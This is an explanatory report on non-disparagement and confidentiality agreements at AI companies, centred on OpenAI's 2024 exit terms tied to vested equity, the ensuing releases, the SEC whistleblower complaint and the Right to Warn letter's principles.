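# Releasing AI company employees from non-disparagement agreements as a signal of credibility

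## What do non-disparagement agreements forbid, and why do they matter at AI companies?

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract, or a clause within one, in which a person promises not to criticise a company. Employers in many industries use these agreements, often in exit paperwork, but they drew little attention in the AI industry until May 2024, when journalists reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or else lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the demand within days. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asking advanced AI companies to let their staff criticise them over the technology's risks.

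A company that releases employees from non-disparagement agreements gives up some control over its reputation, so the release might be evidence that it means what it says about safety. How strong that evidence is depends first on what the agreements forbid. Employees often sign them alongside promises to keep secrets and not to sue, and public discussion tends to confuse the three.

### What each promise blocks

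Suppose a researcher has left an AI company's safety team and wants to say publicly that the team had too little computing power. This is a serious complaint, because experiments on how large models fail require many specialised chips. She could give her opinion that the company never cared enough about the team's work to equip it properly. She could argue from public facts, comparing the computing power the company publicly promised for safety with the few safety papers it later published. Or she could give an internal figure, such as the team's 3 per cent share of the company's chips in her last year.

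A non-disparagement clause blocks all of these statements. *2026 Study of CEO Employment Agreements* (Kalfen, 2026), a survey of contracts at large American companies, describes the clause as a duty to refrain from "negative or derogatory statements about the company, its leadership, or its products". That wording covers true statements as well as false ones. Defamation law generally allows damaging statements that are true, so the clause forbids a great deal of criticism that defamation law does not.

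Some clauses are worded more broadly. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) reproduces one that covers indirect as well as direct statements and protects directors, officers and employees along with the company. The researcher would breach it by blaming the executive who allocated the chips. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a clause from TaskRabbit, a platform for odd jobs, that bars disparagement "in any manner likely to be harmful" to the company or its people. Under a test like that, persuasive evidence would make the researcher's breach clearer because it would be more likely to harm the company.

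A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids a person to disclose non-public information, whether or not it reflects badly on the company. She could not publish the internal figure for the team's share of the chips, even if it were a flattering 40 per cent. An ordinary NDA leaves her free to voice the opinion and to argue from the public record. Some NDAs go further. Sockin and his co-authors cite agreements written to cover information already public, and one from the Weinstein Company, the film producer, that covered any non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the firm and its executives. A cautious person bound by such terms might not voice even the opinion, since she formed it from things she learned at work. Many writers also use "NDA" to refer to non-disparagement agreements, which makes much of the commentary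 and some of the statistics hard to interpret.

In a general release, the departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. The release alone would not block any of the three statements, but it would stop the researcher from suing over, for instance, a dismissal she believed was punishment for complaining about the chips. It matters to free speech because the exit document that contains it often contains a non-disparagement clause too.

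| What the researcher does | Non-disparagement clause | Confidentiality agreement | Waiver of claims in a general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her opinion that the company neglected the team | Forbids | Usually permits | Permits |
| Argues the same from public facts | Forbids | Usually permits | Permits |
| Publishes the internal figure as a criticism | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Sues over her dismissal | Does not usually prevent | Does not usually prevent | Forbids |

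"Release" on its own means the company's act of freeing a person from a non-disparagement clause, unlike a general release, in which the employee gives something up. If the company releases the researcher and changes nothing else, she can state the opinion and argue from the public record, but she still can't disclose the figure. Her listeners know that she knows the figure, so when she says that the team went short, they learn something about it that they wouldn't learn from an outsider making the same argument from public facts.

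### When people sign, and what is ordinary

Employees can agree to such terms when they take a job, while they hold it or when they leave. Those who sign when hired do so before there is anything to criticise. The New York Times reported in 2017 that non-disparagement clauses had become particularly common in technology companies' employment contracts and sometimes appeared in offer letters. On the technology site Slashdot, cdreimer quoted the passage in a post titled *Are Nondisparagement Agreements Silencing Employee Complaints?*

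By the time an employee leaves, she knows what she might say about the company, and the company usually pays for her silence with severance, a sum on top of the wages it already owes. In Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs*, Amy Spurling, who runs a software firm for HR departments, said that companies want departing employees to sign a release giving up their right to sue, and have to offer money to get the signature. She said of the non-disparagement clause, "I've never seen a release agreement that didn't include it."

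That is one practitioner's experience, and firm counts of the clause in ordinary severance letters are hard to find, but other evidence points the same way. In a survey of 350 senior personnel executives reported by BenefitsPRO (2018), 92 per cent said their organisations required a general release in exchange for severance, although the reported figure does not show how many of those documents also banned criticism. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel writes in *Employers Should Review Common Severance Agreement Terms Due to New NLRB Decision* that employers have "routinely" put both confidentiality and non-disparagement provisions in severance agreements. In the best count available, Kalfen found the clause in 63 per cent of 95 chief executives' employment agreements at S&P 500 companies. Chief executives have more bargaining power than most people, so their contracts are an uncertain guide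 to what a researcher would sign.

Confidentiality agreements (NDAs) are better documented. Sockin and his co-authors cite a study of 33,000 workers and 1,800 firms in the United States, which found that NDAs covered 57 per cent of the workforce and that 88 per cent of firms used them for at least some workers. In professional, scientific and technical services, they covered 70 per cent of workers. HR Dive reported a more recent figure of about 45 per cent of workers, from Pennsylvania State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices. That figure is weak evidence of a decline because it comes from a much smaller sample and relies on workers' own reports.

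Lifelong non-disparagement terms are common in chief executives' contracts. Among the contracts that contained a non-disparagement clause, 85 per cent set no end date, whereas promises not to join a competitor typically lapsed after one or two years. Companies outside the technology industry also use sweeping language. The telecom retailer Prime Communications wrote severance clauses meant to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). The American labour board ruled against those clauses in April 2026.

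The penalty is a better test of whether a clause is boilerplate. In an ordinary exit, an employee who wants to remain free to criticize the company can refuse to sign, but she loses her severance. In Fortune's examples from the layoffs at Twitter and Salesforce, that was three and five months of pay. If she signs and then speaks, the company can go to court or withhold what it still owes her. Of the chief executives' contracts, 84 per cent allowed the company to seek a court order against breaches of their restrictive clauses, 38 per cent provided for forfeiture of severance, and 16 per cent for recovery of severance already paid. Suing ordinary workers is seldom worth the expense, and Omar Ochoa, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs, told Fortune that the agreement often serves as a deterrent.

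Some employers put more than severance at risk. In the HR Policy Association's *Non-Competes & Restrictive Covenants Survey Results* (2023), which drew 128 responses, 51 per cent said that disparaging the company could lead to forfeiture, and 83 per cent said the same of breaking confidentiality. The survey did not cover whether employees could forfeit shares they had already earned, a question that matters a great deal at an AI company.

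### Vested equity

Start-ups pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or, in OpenAI's case, units that carry a right to part of the company's profits. An employee earns a grant in instalments by staying at the company, and the instalments she has earned are called vested. If a grant of 4,000 units vests evenly over four years and she leaves after three, she keeps 3,000 units and loses the other 1,000. She expects that loss, but she regards the vested units as pay that the company can no more take back than last year's salary.

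Vested equity can easily become most of what a researcher owns. Start-up employees often take the larger part of their expected compensation as equity, which accumulates while their salary goes on tax, rent and living costs. If the company's value rises tenfold, the value of the equity rises with it. A researcher cannot easily sell her shares, because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange and holders usually have to wait for a sale that the company arranges or allows. Her former employer can therefore still have power over her savings for years after she leaves.

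A leaver who turns down severance forgoes a few months of money that she had never earned. But Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Futurism, reported that an OpenAI leaver who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose vested equity "likely worth millions of dollars". The paperwork can also leave a new recruit unaware of the restriction. A commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a lifetime ban on criticism is not a standard part of a general release, a term commonly understood to mean a waiver of legal claims. Spurling's remark about release agreements does not contradict this, because she was describing the whole package that a laid-off worker signs for severance. An employee who had read only that she must one day sign "a general release" would have had little reason to expect a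 ban on criticizing the company.

### Why outsiders depend on insiders

A telecom retailer's customers can judge most of what matters to them by using the product, but the public has much less to go on with a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see which safety tests the company skipped before launch, what its staff found in models it never sold, or how it allocated its computing chips. Hilton and the other signatories of the June letter wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. They added that the companies had, at the time, only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Legislators have since added some duties,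 but a government that receives a report still relies largely on the company's account of itself. Employees are among the few people who can check that account against what they saw.

The law protects them unevenly. Whistleblower statutes mostly cover people who report illegal conduct, and Hilton and colleagues objected that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The researcher's complaint is an example. In general, no law requires a company to use a set share of its chips for safety, so a company that gives its safety team too few has probably broken none, and the statutes do little for her. The usual exception to non-disparagement clauses has the same limit. According to Fortune's article, knowledge of something illegal usually falls outside the agreement, which helps a person who has uncovered fraud but not one who thinks that her former employer is lawfully taking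 a terrible risk.

There is evidence from other workplaces that such contracts keep information from the public. In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using them to conceal various kinds of unlawful conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr compared reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers, from before and after the change. They compared industries that used NDAs heavily with those that used them lightly, and the three states with states that had not changed their rules.

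The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the published results. The average employer's rating fell by about 6 per cent, with the fall concentrated among firms that already rated poorly. Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros". Silence had made the worse employers look better than they were, so job seekers had found it harder to pick out the better ones.

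The result applies only partly to AI companies. Those laws freed very large numbers of workers to describe unlawful treatment, which they could do anonymously online. An AI safety team may have only a few dozen members, so former colleagues would recognise the author of a single paragraph, and the team's complaints concern technical judgements that break no law. Lifting a contractual ban probably does bring out criticism that people had held back, but the study does not show how much would come from an AI company's employees.

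Releasing employees from these agreements might have two effects. It would let outsiders learn from the employees' criticism, whatever the company's reasons for allowing it. It might also reveal the company's character, if a company with something to hide would have refused. In *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary employers can show their quality this way. They argue that a firm that gives up NDAs on its own suffers all the harm of its employees' complaints and gains no credible signal in return. They allow that job seekers might be able to see which firms use NDAs, and a public release by a well-known AI developer is easier to observe than the fine print of an ordinary contract. A company that releases its researchers because of embarrassing press coverage reveals little about its character, but its researchers are just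 as free to speak.

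## What did OpenAI demand of departing staff, and what did it give up in 2024?

OpenAI had leverage over departing staff because of the equity they had already earned. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) gave the first public account of the arrangement on 17 May 2024, and Vox published the key documents five days later. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time.

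### How the exit papers worked

Suppose the researcher with 3,000 vested units resigns from OpenAI in early 2024. Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles staff equity, she loses the units if she does not sign a general release within 60 days. The documents also let OpenAI reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismisses to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who may take part in its occasional equity sales.

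A departing employee may have first learned of the rule from her separation letter, which told her that she had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep her vested units. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then its vice-president of people, signed the letter that Vox obtained.

OpenAI wrote that release. Besides a waiver of legal claims, it contained a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause that forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. It also forbade her to acknowledge that the agreement existed. She could lose her 3,000 units if she refused to sign or if she later broke the agreement.

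In an ordinary exit, the departing employee would have received severance in return for signing. OpenAI's agreement, which its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed, offered her only her already vested equity. This matters legally as well as morally, because a contract usually binds a person only if she gets something in return, which lawyers call consideration. If the equity was already fully hers, OpenAI was giving her nothing new. OpenAI could have answered that its incorporation documents had made the equity conditional from the start, so the agreement gave her the right to keep it. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

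The incorporation documents allowed departing staff 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers OpenAI sent expired after seven. One leaver asked for another week to have the papers reviewed, but a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone and that OpenAI was doing things "by the book". Vox's Kelsey Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law about that claim. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

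Most departing employees gave in and signed. One refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be unable to sell them at company-run sales.

The ban on mentioning the agreement made the other terms more effective. Former employees could not even tell a journalist that they had signed something that kept them from talking, so outsiders could not tell whether they were content or had been silenced. A recruit who asked former staff about OpenAI's exit terms would have got no useful answer. Two leaders of the company's work on long-term safety, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the week of Piper's report. She wrote that speculation about their reasons had spread because nobody who had worked at OpenAI was talking.

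### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, had left OpenAI without signing the exit papers. He wrote that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems generally smarter than humans. According to Piper, he publicly confirmed that he had to give up what would probably have become a huge sum of money, though she gave no figure.

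Because he had not signed, he could describe the agreement without breaching it. He was one of the few people to do so by name, since those who had signed could not even acknowledge that it existed. His choice also gives listeners some reason to think he was sincere, though not that he was right about OpenAI. Someone who merely disliked his former managers would probably not have risked so much money for the freedom to say so.

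Kokotajlo's account and OpenAI's insistence that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity can both be true, though they seem to conflict. He refused to sign on the understanding that he would lose his units, and OpenAI may not have gone on to cancel them. Departing staff had to decide whether to sign based on the loss OpenAI had led them to expect.

### From the first report to the memo

OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions in time for publication on 17 May. It then sent her a statement saying that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity, and would not do so if people declined to sign a release or a non-disparagement agreement. People close to the company told her this changed the policy as they understood it. When she asked whether it did, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

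Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized on X the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said OpenAI had never used it and promised it never would. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." The post removed much of the threat against people who had not yet signed. Critics objected that it did too little for former employees, many of whom had already agreed not to criticize the company.

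In a message to staff that Vox obtained, Kwon wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

On 22 May Vox published the documents signed by Altman, Kwon and other executives. OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from the promises they had already made, unless those promises were mutual. It wrote to the former employees on 23 May.

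OpenAI's concessions therefore grew over six days, from a promise about equity to a release from the ban on criticism, while reporters were publishing evidence against the company. Kwon's message is the best evidence that OpenAI would have acted anyway, because if his team had found the problem in April, some reform may have been under way before Piper wrote anything. But the message, as Vox quoted it, concerned the equity provision and gives no sign that OpenAI had been planning the larger concession of freeing people who had already signed.

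### What did Altman know?

In his apology, Altman claimed that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known what was happening. Nobody seems to have produced a case of cancelled units, so the claim about equity stands. But it is a limited defence, because a threat can keep people quiet for years even if the company never acts on it.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to assess. The holding company's incorporation documents, which contain the 60-day rule and the discretionary powers, are dated 10 April 2023. Piper reported that all three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. When she asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not address the question. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that Altman did know.

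Altman could plausibly have signed the documents without knowing about the clause, since chief executives do not read every clause of the long legal documents that lawyers prepare for them. If the provision dated from 2019, as Kwon wrote, the 2023 documents may have carried old language forward. The separation letter and the confidentiality agreement, which leavers saw, bore other executives' names. Altman's phrase "this was happening" could also refer to the pressure on leavers, which he might not have known about even if he knew that the clause existed. However, the clause governed equity that made up most of many employees' expected pay, and the company's representative described the threat as true for everyone. The signatures prove that Altman formally approved the power, but not that he had read the clause or knew how his staff were using it.

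In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of betraying its non-profit mission. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, who had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how far he was involved in them. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, Markov based this conclusion on Altman's denial and the signed documents that surfaced afterwards. His declaration is therefore mostly an insider's interpretation of evidence that Vox had already published.

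The court never tested the claims in the former OpenAI employees' brief. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The case went to trial in spring 2026, and Altman's honesty was a large part of it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from former OpenAI figures, including Sutskever and the former board member Helen Toner. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that a lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, and he replied that there were surely times in his life when he had not. These questions were about his general character,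 and the trial does not appear to have produced new evidence about the exit papers. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI and Altman. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle what Altman knew in 2023, because Musk's claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

### The memo of 23 May

OpenAI addressed the memo to each former employee and shared it with current staff. CNBC, which saw a copy, reported that before making its promises, OpenAI conceded that it might have told the recipient to sign a general release with a non-disparagement provision in order to keep their vested units.

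OpenAI wrote of former employees' equity that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement. This protected people who had refused to sign, such as Kokotajlo, as well as those who had signed and might now want to speak out. It cost OpenAI no money, since by its own account it had never taken back any units, but the company gave up a threat that had made most departing employees sign. The promise left open whether OpenAI could still exclude critics from its equity sales.

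According to CNBC, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they might have signed. (Non-solicitation terms stop a person from recruiting former colleagues or courting the company's customers.) In its statement to the press, OpenAI went further and said it would "release" former employees from their obligations. A release ends the obligation, whereas a promise not to enforce leaves the clause in the contract, and the former employee has to rely on the company to keep its word. Someone who wanted to criticise OpenAI the following week could reasonably have felt safe under either wording, but the difference mattered more to someone thinking of doing so ten years later, under different management.

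OpenAI promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit documents for people who had yet to leave. These people had an announcement about what OpenAI would ask them to sign, whereas past leavers each received a letter they could keep, with a commitment about their existing contracts. The word "standard" also left room for special terms in individually negotiated exits, such as that of a senior executive leaving after a dispute.

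OpenAI did not release former employees whose non-disparagement provision was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. There is an ordinary reason for this exclusion: if OpenAI had freed these employees while remaining bound itself, it would have been open to attacks that it could not answer in kind. OpenAI could have offered to end both promises together, but it did not do so in its statement.

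OpenAI did not identify the former employees excluded from the release either. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covers "a majority" of past employees, so the excluded minority could be sizeable. An employee needs bargaining power to get her employer to promise not to disparage her, so the exception probably applied mostly to senior people and those who left after a conflict. They are also likely to know more than most about how the company made its decisions.

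In *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor pointed out that the news reports did not say that all former employees had received the memo. OpenAI could have sent it to only some of them, received the same press coverage, and left prominent safety researchers bound by their agreements. Those researchers could not have complained, because even acknowledging the agreement breached it. There is no good evidence that OpenAI did this, but it was hard to rule out, since a former employee might have been silent because she was still bound or only because she had nothing to say.

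None of these promises changed employees' confidentiality obligations, so the researcher still could not publish her team's share of the chips. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of the Raising Concerns Policy that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

### The complaint to the SEC

People released from a ban on public criticism may still be restricted from reporting to the authorities. In June 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets and prohibits contracts that impede people from reporting to it. On 1 July they followed up with a letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. Senator Chuck Grassley's office passed the letter to reporters, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing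 dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made it public on 13 July.

The whistleblowers made four allegations about OpenAI's contracts, which Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a member of the House of Representatives, later quoted in a letter of their own. An employee who believes that OpenAI has misled its investors about a safety problem would run into each of them:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, so her report could count as forbidden criticism.
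- She needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and asking for it would reveal that she was about to report.
- She had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the whistleblowers said that these contained securities violations. She could not safely show the regulator the contract that was restricting her.
- She had to waive the payments that Congress created to reward and support people who report to the SEC. This would not forbid a report, but it would remove the money that might make up for a ruined career.

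Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, added that the agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. No regulator or court is known to have confirmed the complainants' descriptions of the agreements.

They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained a non-disclosure clause. They also wanted OpenAI to tell past and current employees that they could report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously. They argued that enforcement was still critical despite OpenAI's May contract reforms, because AI companies would otherwise continue to signal to employees that they must keep quiet.

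Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms addressed only the first allegation. OpenAI was relying on its policy to answer the other three, which is weak reassurance to an employee whose signed contract appears to contradict that policy.

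Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. Since then, no enforcement action arising from the complaint appears to have become public.

### What OpenAI told Congress

On 22 July, Schatz (2024) and four other senators wrote to Altman with twelve questions, mostly about safety. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees. They also asked whether the company would remove other provisions that could be used to punish critics, such as the power to exclude them from equity sales.

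Kwon replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported his pledge that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, though the exception for mutual ones remained. He also repeated that OpenAI would not cancel vested units, which did not answer the senators' question about equity sales.

Grassley (2024) wrote separately on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice in July. Also on 1 August, Altman posted on X that in May the company had "voided" the non-disparagement terms and the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity. A spokesperson also said the terms had been "voided", for "all current and former employees", in The Washington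 Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Grassley's office said that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents.

OpenAI had by then described the same concession in several ways:

| Date in 2024 | Where OpenAI made the statement | What it said about non-disparagement terms | Exception for mutual agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Statement to Vox | It was releasing former employees from them | Yes |
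| 23 May | Memo to former employees, as CNBC reported it | It would not enforce them | Yes, in the statement to the press |
| 31 July | Kwon's letter to the five senators | It had voided them, in Warren and Trahan's summary; it would not enforce them, in Bloomberg's | Yes, in Bloomberg's summary |
| 1 August | Altman's post and the spokesperson's reply to Grassley | It had voided them | Not mentioned |

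Over the summer, OpenAI went from promising not to use the clause to claiming that it no longer had any force. The company also stopped mentioning the exception for mutual agreements in its public statements, although Kwon had apparently restated it to the senators a day earlier. A former executive with a mutual agreement who read only Altman's post would have thought she was free to criticise OpenAI, but Bloomberg's account of Kwon's letter would have led her to conclude that she was still bound. The mismatch may be just loose drafting, but a mistake could have been expensive for her.

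Publishing the documents would have cleared this up, and Warren and Trahan asked for them on 8 August: the May memo, a follow-up message OpenAI said it had sent in July, and the contracts it had updated that month. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook, which allowed reports to government agencies, conflicted with an employment or severance agreement. The answer would have shown whether employees could safely rely on OpenAI's policy when their contracts contradicted it.

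In the full text of its Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) now tells staff that they are always free to report concerns to an outside authority without notifying the company first. The whistleblowers had said that employees' contracts required them to get the company's consent, which an employee who trusts the policy no longer has to ask for. But the policy's main text contains no rule for conflicts with a signed agreement, and it does not mention the waived payments.

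## What did the Right to Warn letter ask for, and which requests have been met?

Thirteen current and former employees of two AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They asked for much more than OpenAI had offered in its message to former employees twelve days earlier. Eleven were from OpenAI, seven of them former employees and four current, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

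Daniel Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, organised the letter, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The initiative is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. Kokotajlo had said that the equity he put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the group without charge.

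OpenAI's concessions in May had done little for current employees, or for anyone whose evidence was confidential. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, welcomed the concessions but wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", quoted in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. The group asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who also signed, described them as principles, not laws. He expected that companies would need to work out the details, but thought that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly keeping to them.

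### What each principle would change

**Criticism and vested equity.** The letter asks companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This is narrower than what OpenAI had already promised, since a company could still forbid criticism unrelated to risk. But the letter makes no exception for mutual agreements, and "hindering" covers more than cancelling equity. For example, a company that bars a critic from its equity sales hinders her benefit even if she still owns every unit. According to Saunders, this principle concerns opinions and public information, so the researcher from the earlier example still could not publish her team's share of the chips.

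The letter asked companies to set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Hilton argued that employees who discover that their company has broken a commitment have nobody to turn to except the company itself. The anonymity needs to be verifiable because employees who distrust the company have little reason to trust its promise of anonymity. The independent organisation matters because a regulator may have no power over a danger that breaks no law, and a board may hear only management's side.

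**Open criticism.** A company would let its current and former employees raise risk-related concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. This would help current employees most, because a company that has removed every non-disparagement clause can still dismiss someone for a critical post. The exception for trade secrets is narrower than an ordinary confidentiality agreement. For example, the safety team's share of a company's chips is certainly confidential, but less clearly a trade secret. The letter did not settle such cases, and a company that defined its intellectual property broadly enough could claim to follow the principle while forbidding most informed criticism.

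**Publishing confidential information.** The letter asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go to the public.

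If the researcher's company has a good process, she reports the shortage of chips through it and publishes the figure only if the process fails. If the company has no such process, she can publish straight away. A company can therefore greatly reduce its exposure to public disclosure by building a process that works. But the signatories did not say who decides whether a process has failed. If the board hears her out, considers the evidence and disagrees, she may think the process has failed while the board thinks it worked.

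This principle would burden a company the most. Criticism damages its reputation, and an anonymous channel takes money and management time. But a company can answer criticism and correct the fault, while it cannot recall a published secret. A document that reveals a safety problem might also show competitors how the company trains its models, or attackers where its security is weak. The company would also lose its main deterrents against leaks. Hilton wrote that OpenAI's sign-on agreements had historically threatened employees with the loss of vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality.

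### Would companies trust safety staff less?

Safety researchers need to see unreleased models, test results and launch plans, and they often depend on colleagues to show them. If a researcher could publish confidential material once she judged that other ways of raising a concern had failed, a product manager would have a reason to leave her out of the meeting about whether a model was ready. The company might then become less safe, because the people best able to recognise a danger would hear about it last. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to whistleblowers, concedes that executives have reason to fear staff who release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

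The signatories' conditions partly address this. An employee who followed them would not publish over an ordinary disagreement about a launch. Before publishing, she would raise her concern through a process that reached the board, a regulator and independent experts. Ziegler told CNN, as quoted by AIWI, that employees should be able to speak out "in targeted ways".

Some of the worry remains, because colleagues could not know in advance when an employee would decide that the process had failed. The principle might make leaks more likely by reducing the penalty, but any employee with access to a secret can already leak it, so managers already have to decide whom to trust. No frontier company appears to have adopted the principle, so there is no direct evidence of how many safety staff would lose access. The objection is much weaker against anonymous reports to a regulator, which need not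 reveal anything to competitors.

Companies can also stop trusting people who have published nothing. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

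### What the companies said in June 2024

OpenAI did not adopt the four principles. In a statement reported by TIME, its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by members of its board, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Neither was a response to the letter, since OpenAI had opened the hotline in April and set up the committee in late May.

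Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) carried a fuller reply from OpenAI, which said that it valued open dialogue but that discussion must not jeopardise the security of its technology. It worried that disclosures could reach "bad actors" and harm the United States' lead in AI. This is a serious argument against letting individual employees decide when to publish confidential information, but a poor one against a channel to an independent organisation, which could keep the information secret.

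Google DeepMind did not comment publicly or respond to TIME. Ziegler was sceptical of OpenAI's reply, saying that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments under such commercial pressure.

### Anonymous reporting since the letter

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The AI safety category in the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered violations of law, regulation or company policy, so the researcher could hardly have used it to complain about the chip shortage unless the shortage broke a rule. Transformer also criticised OpenAI for routing reports through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

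OpenAI replaced this with a thirteen-page policy dated 12 January 2026, which accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. That is close to what the signatories meant by a risk-related concern. Under the new policy, the researcher could report the shortage without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

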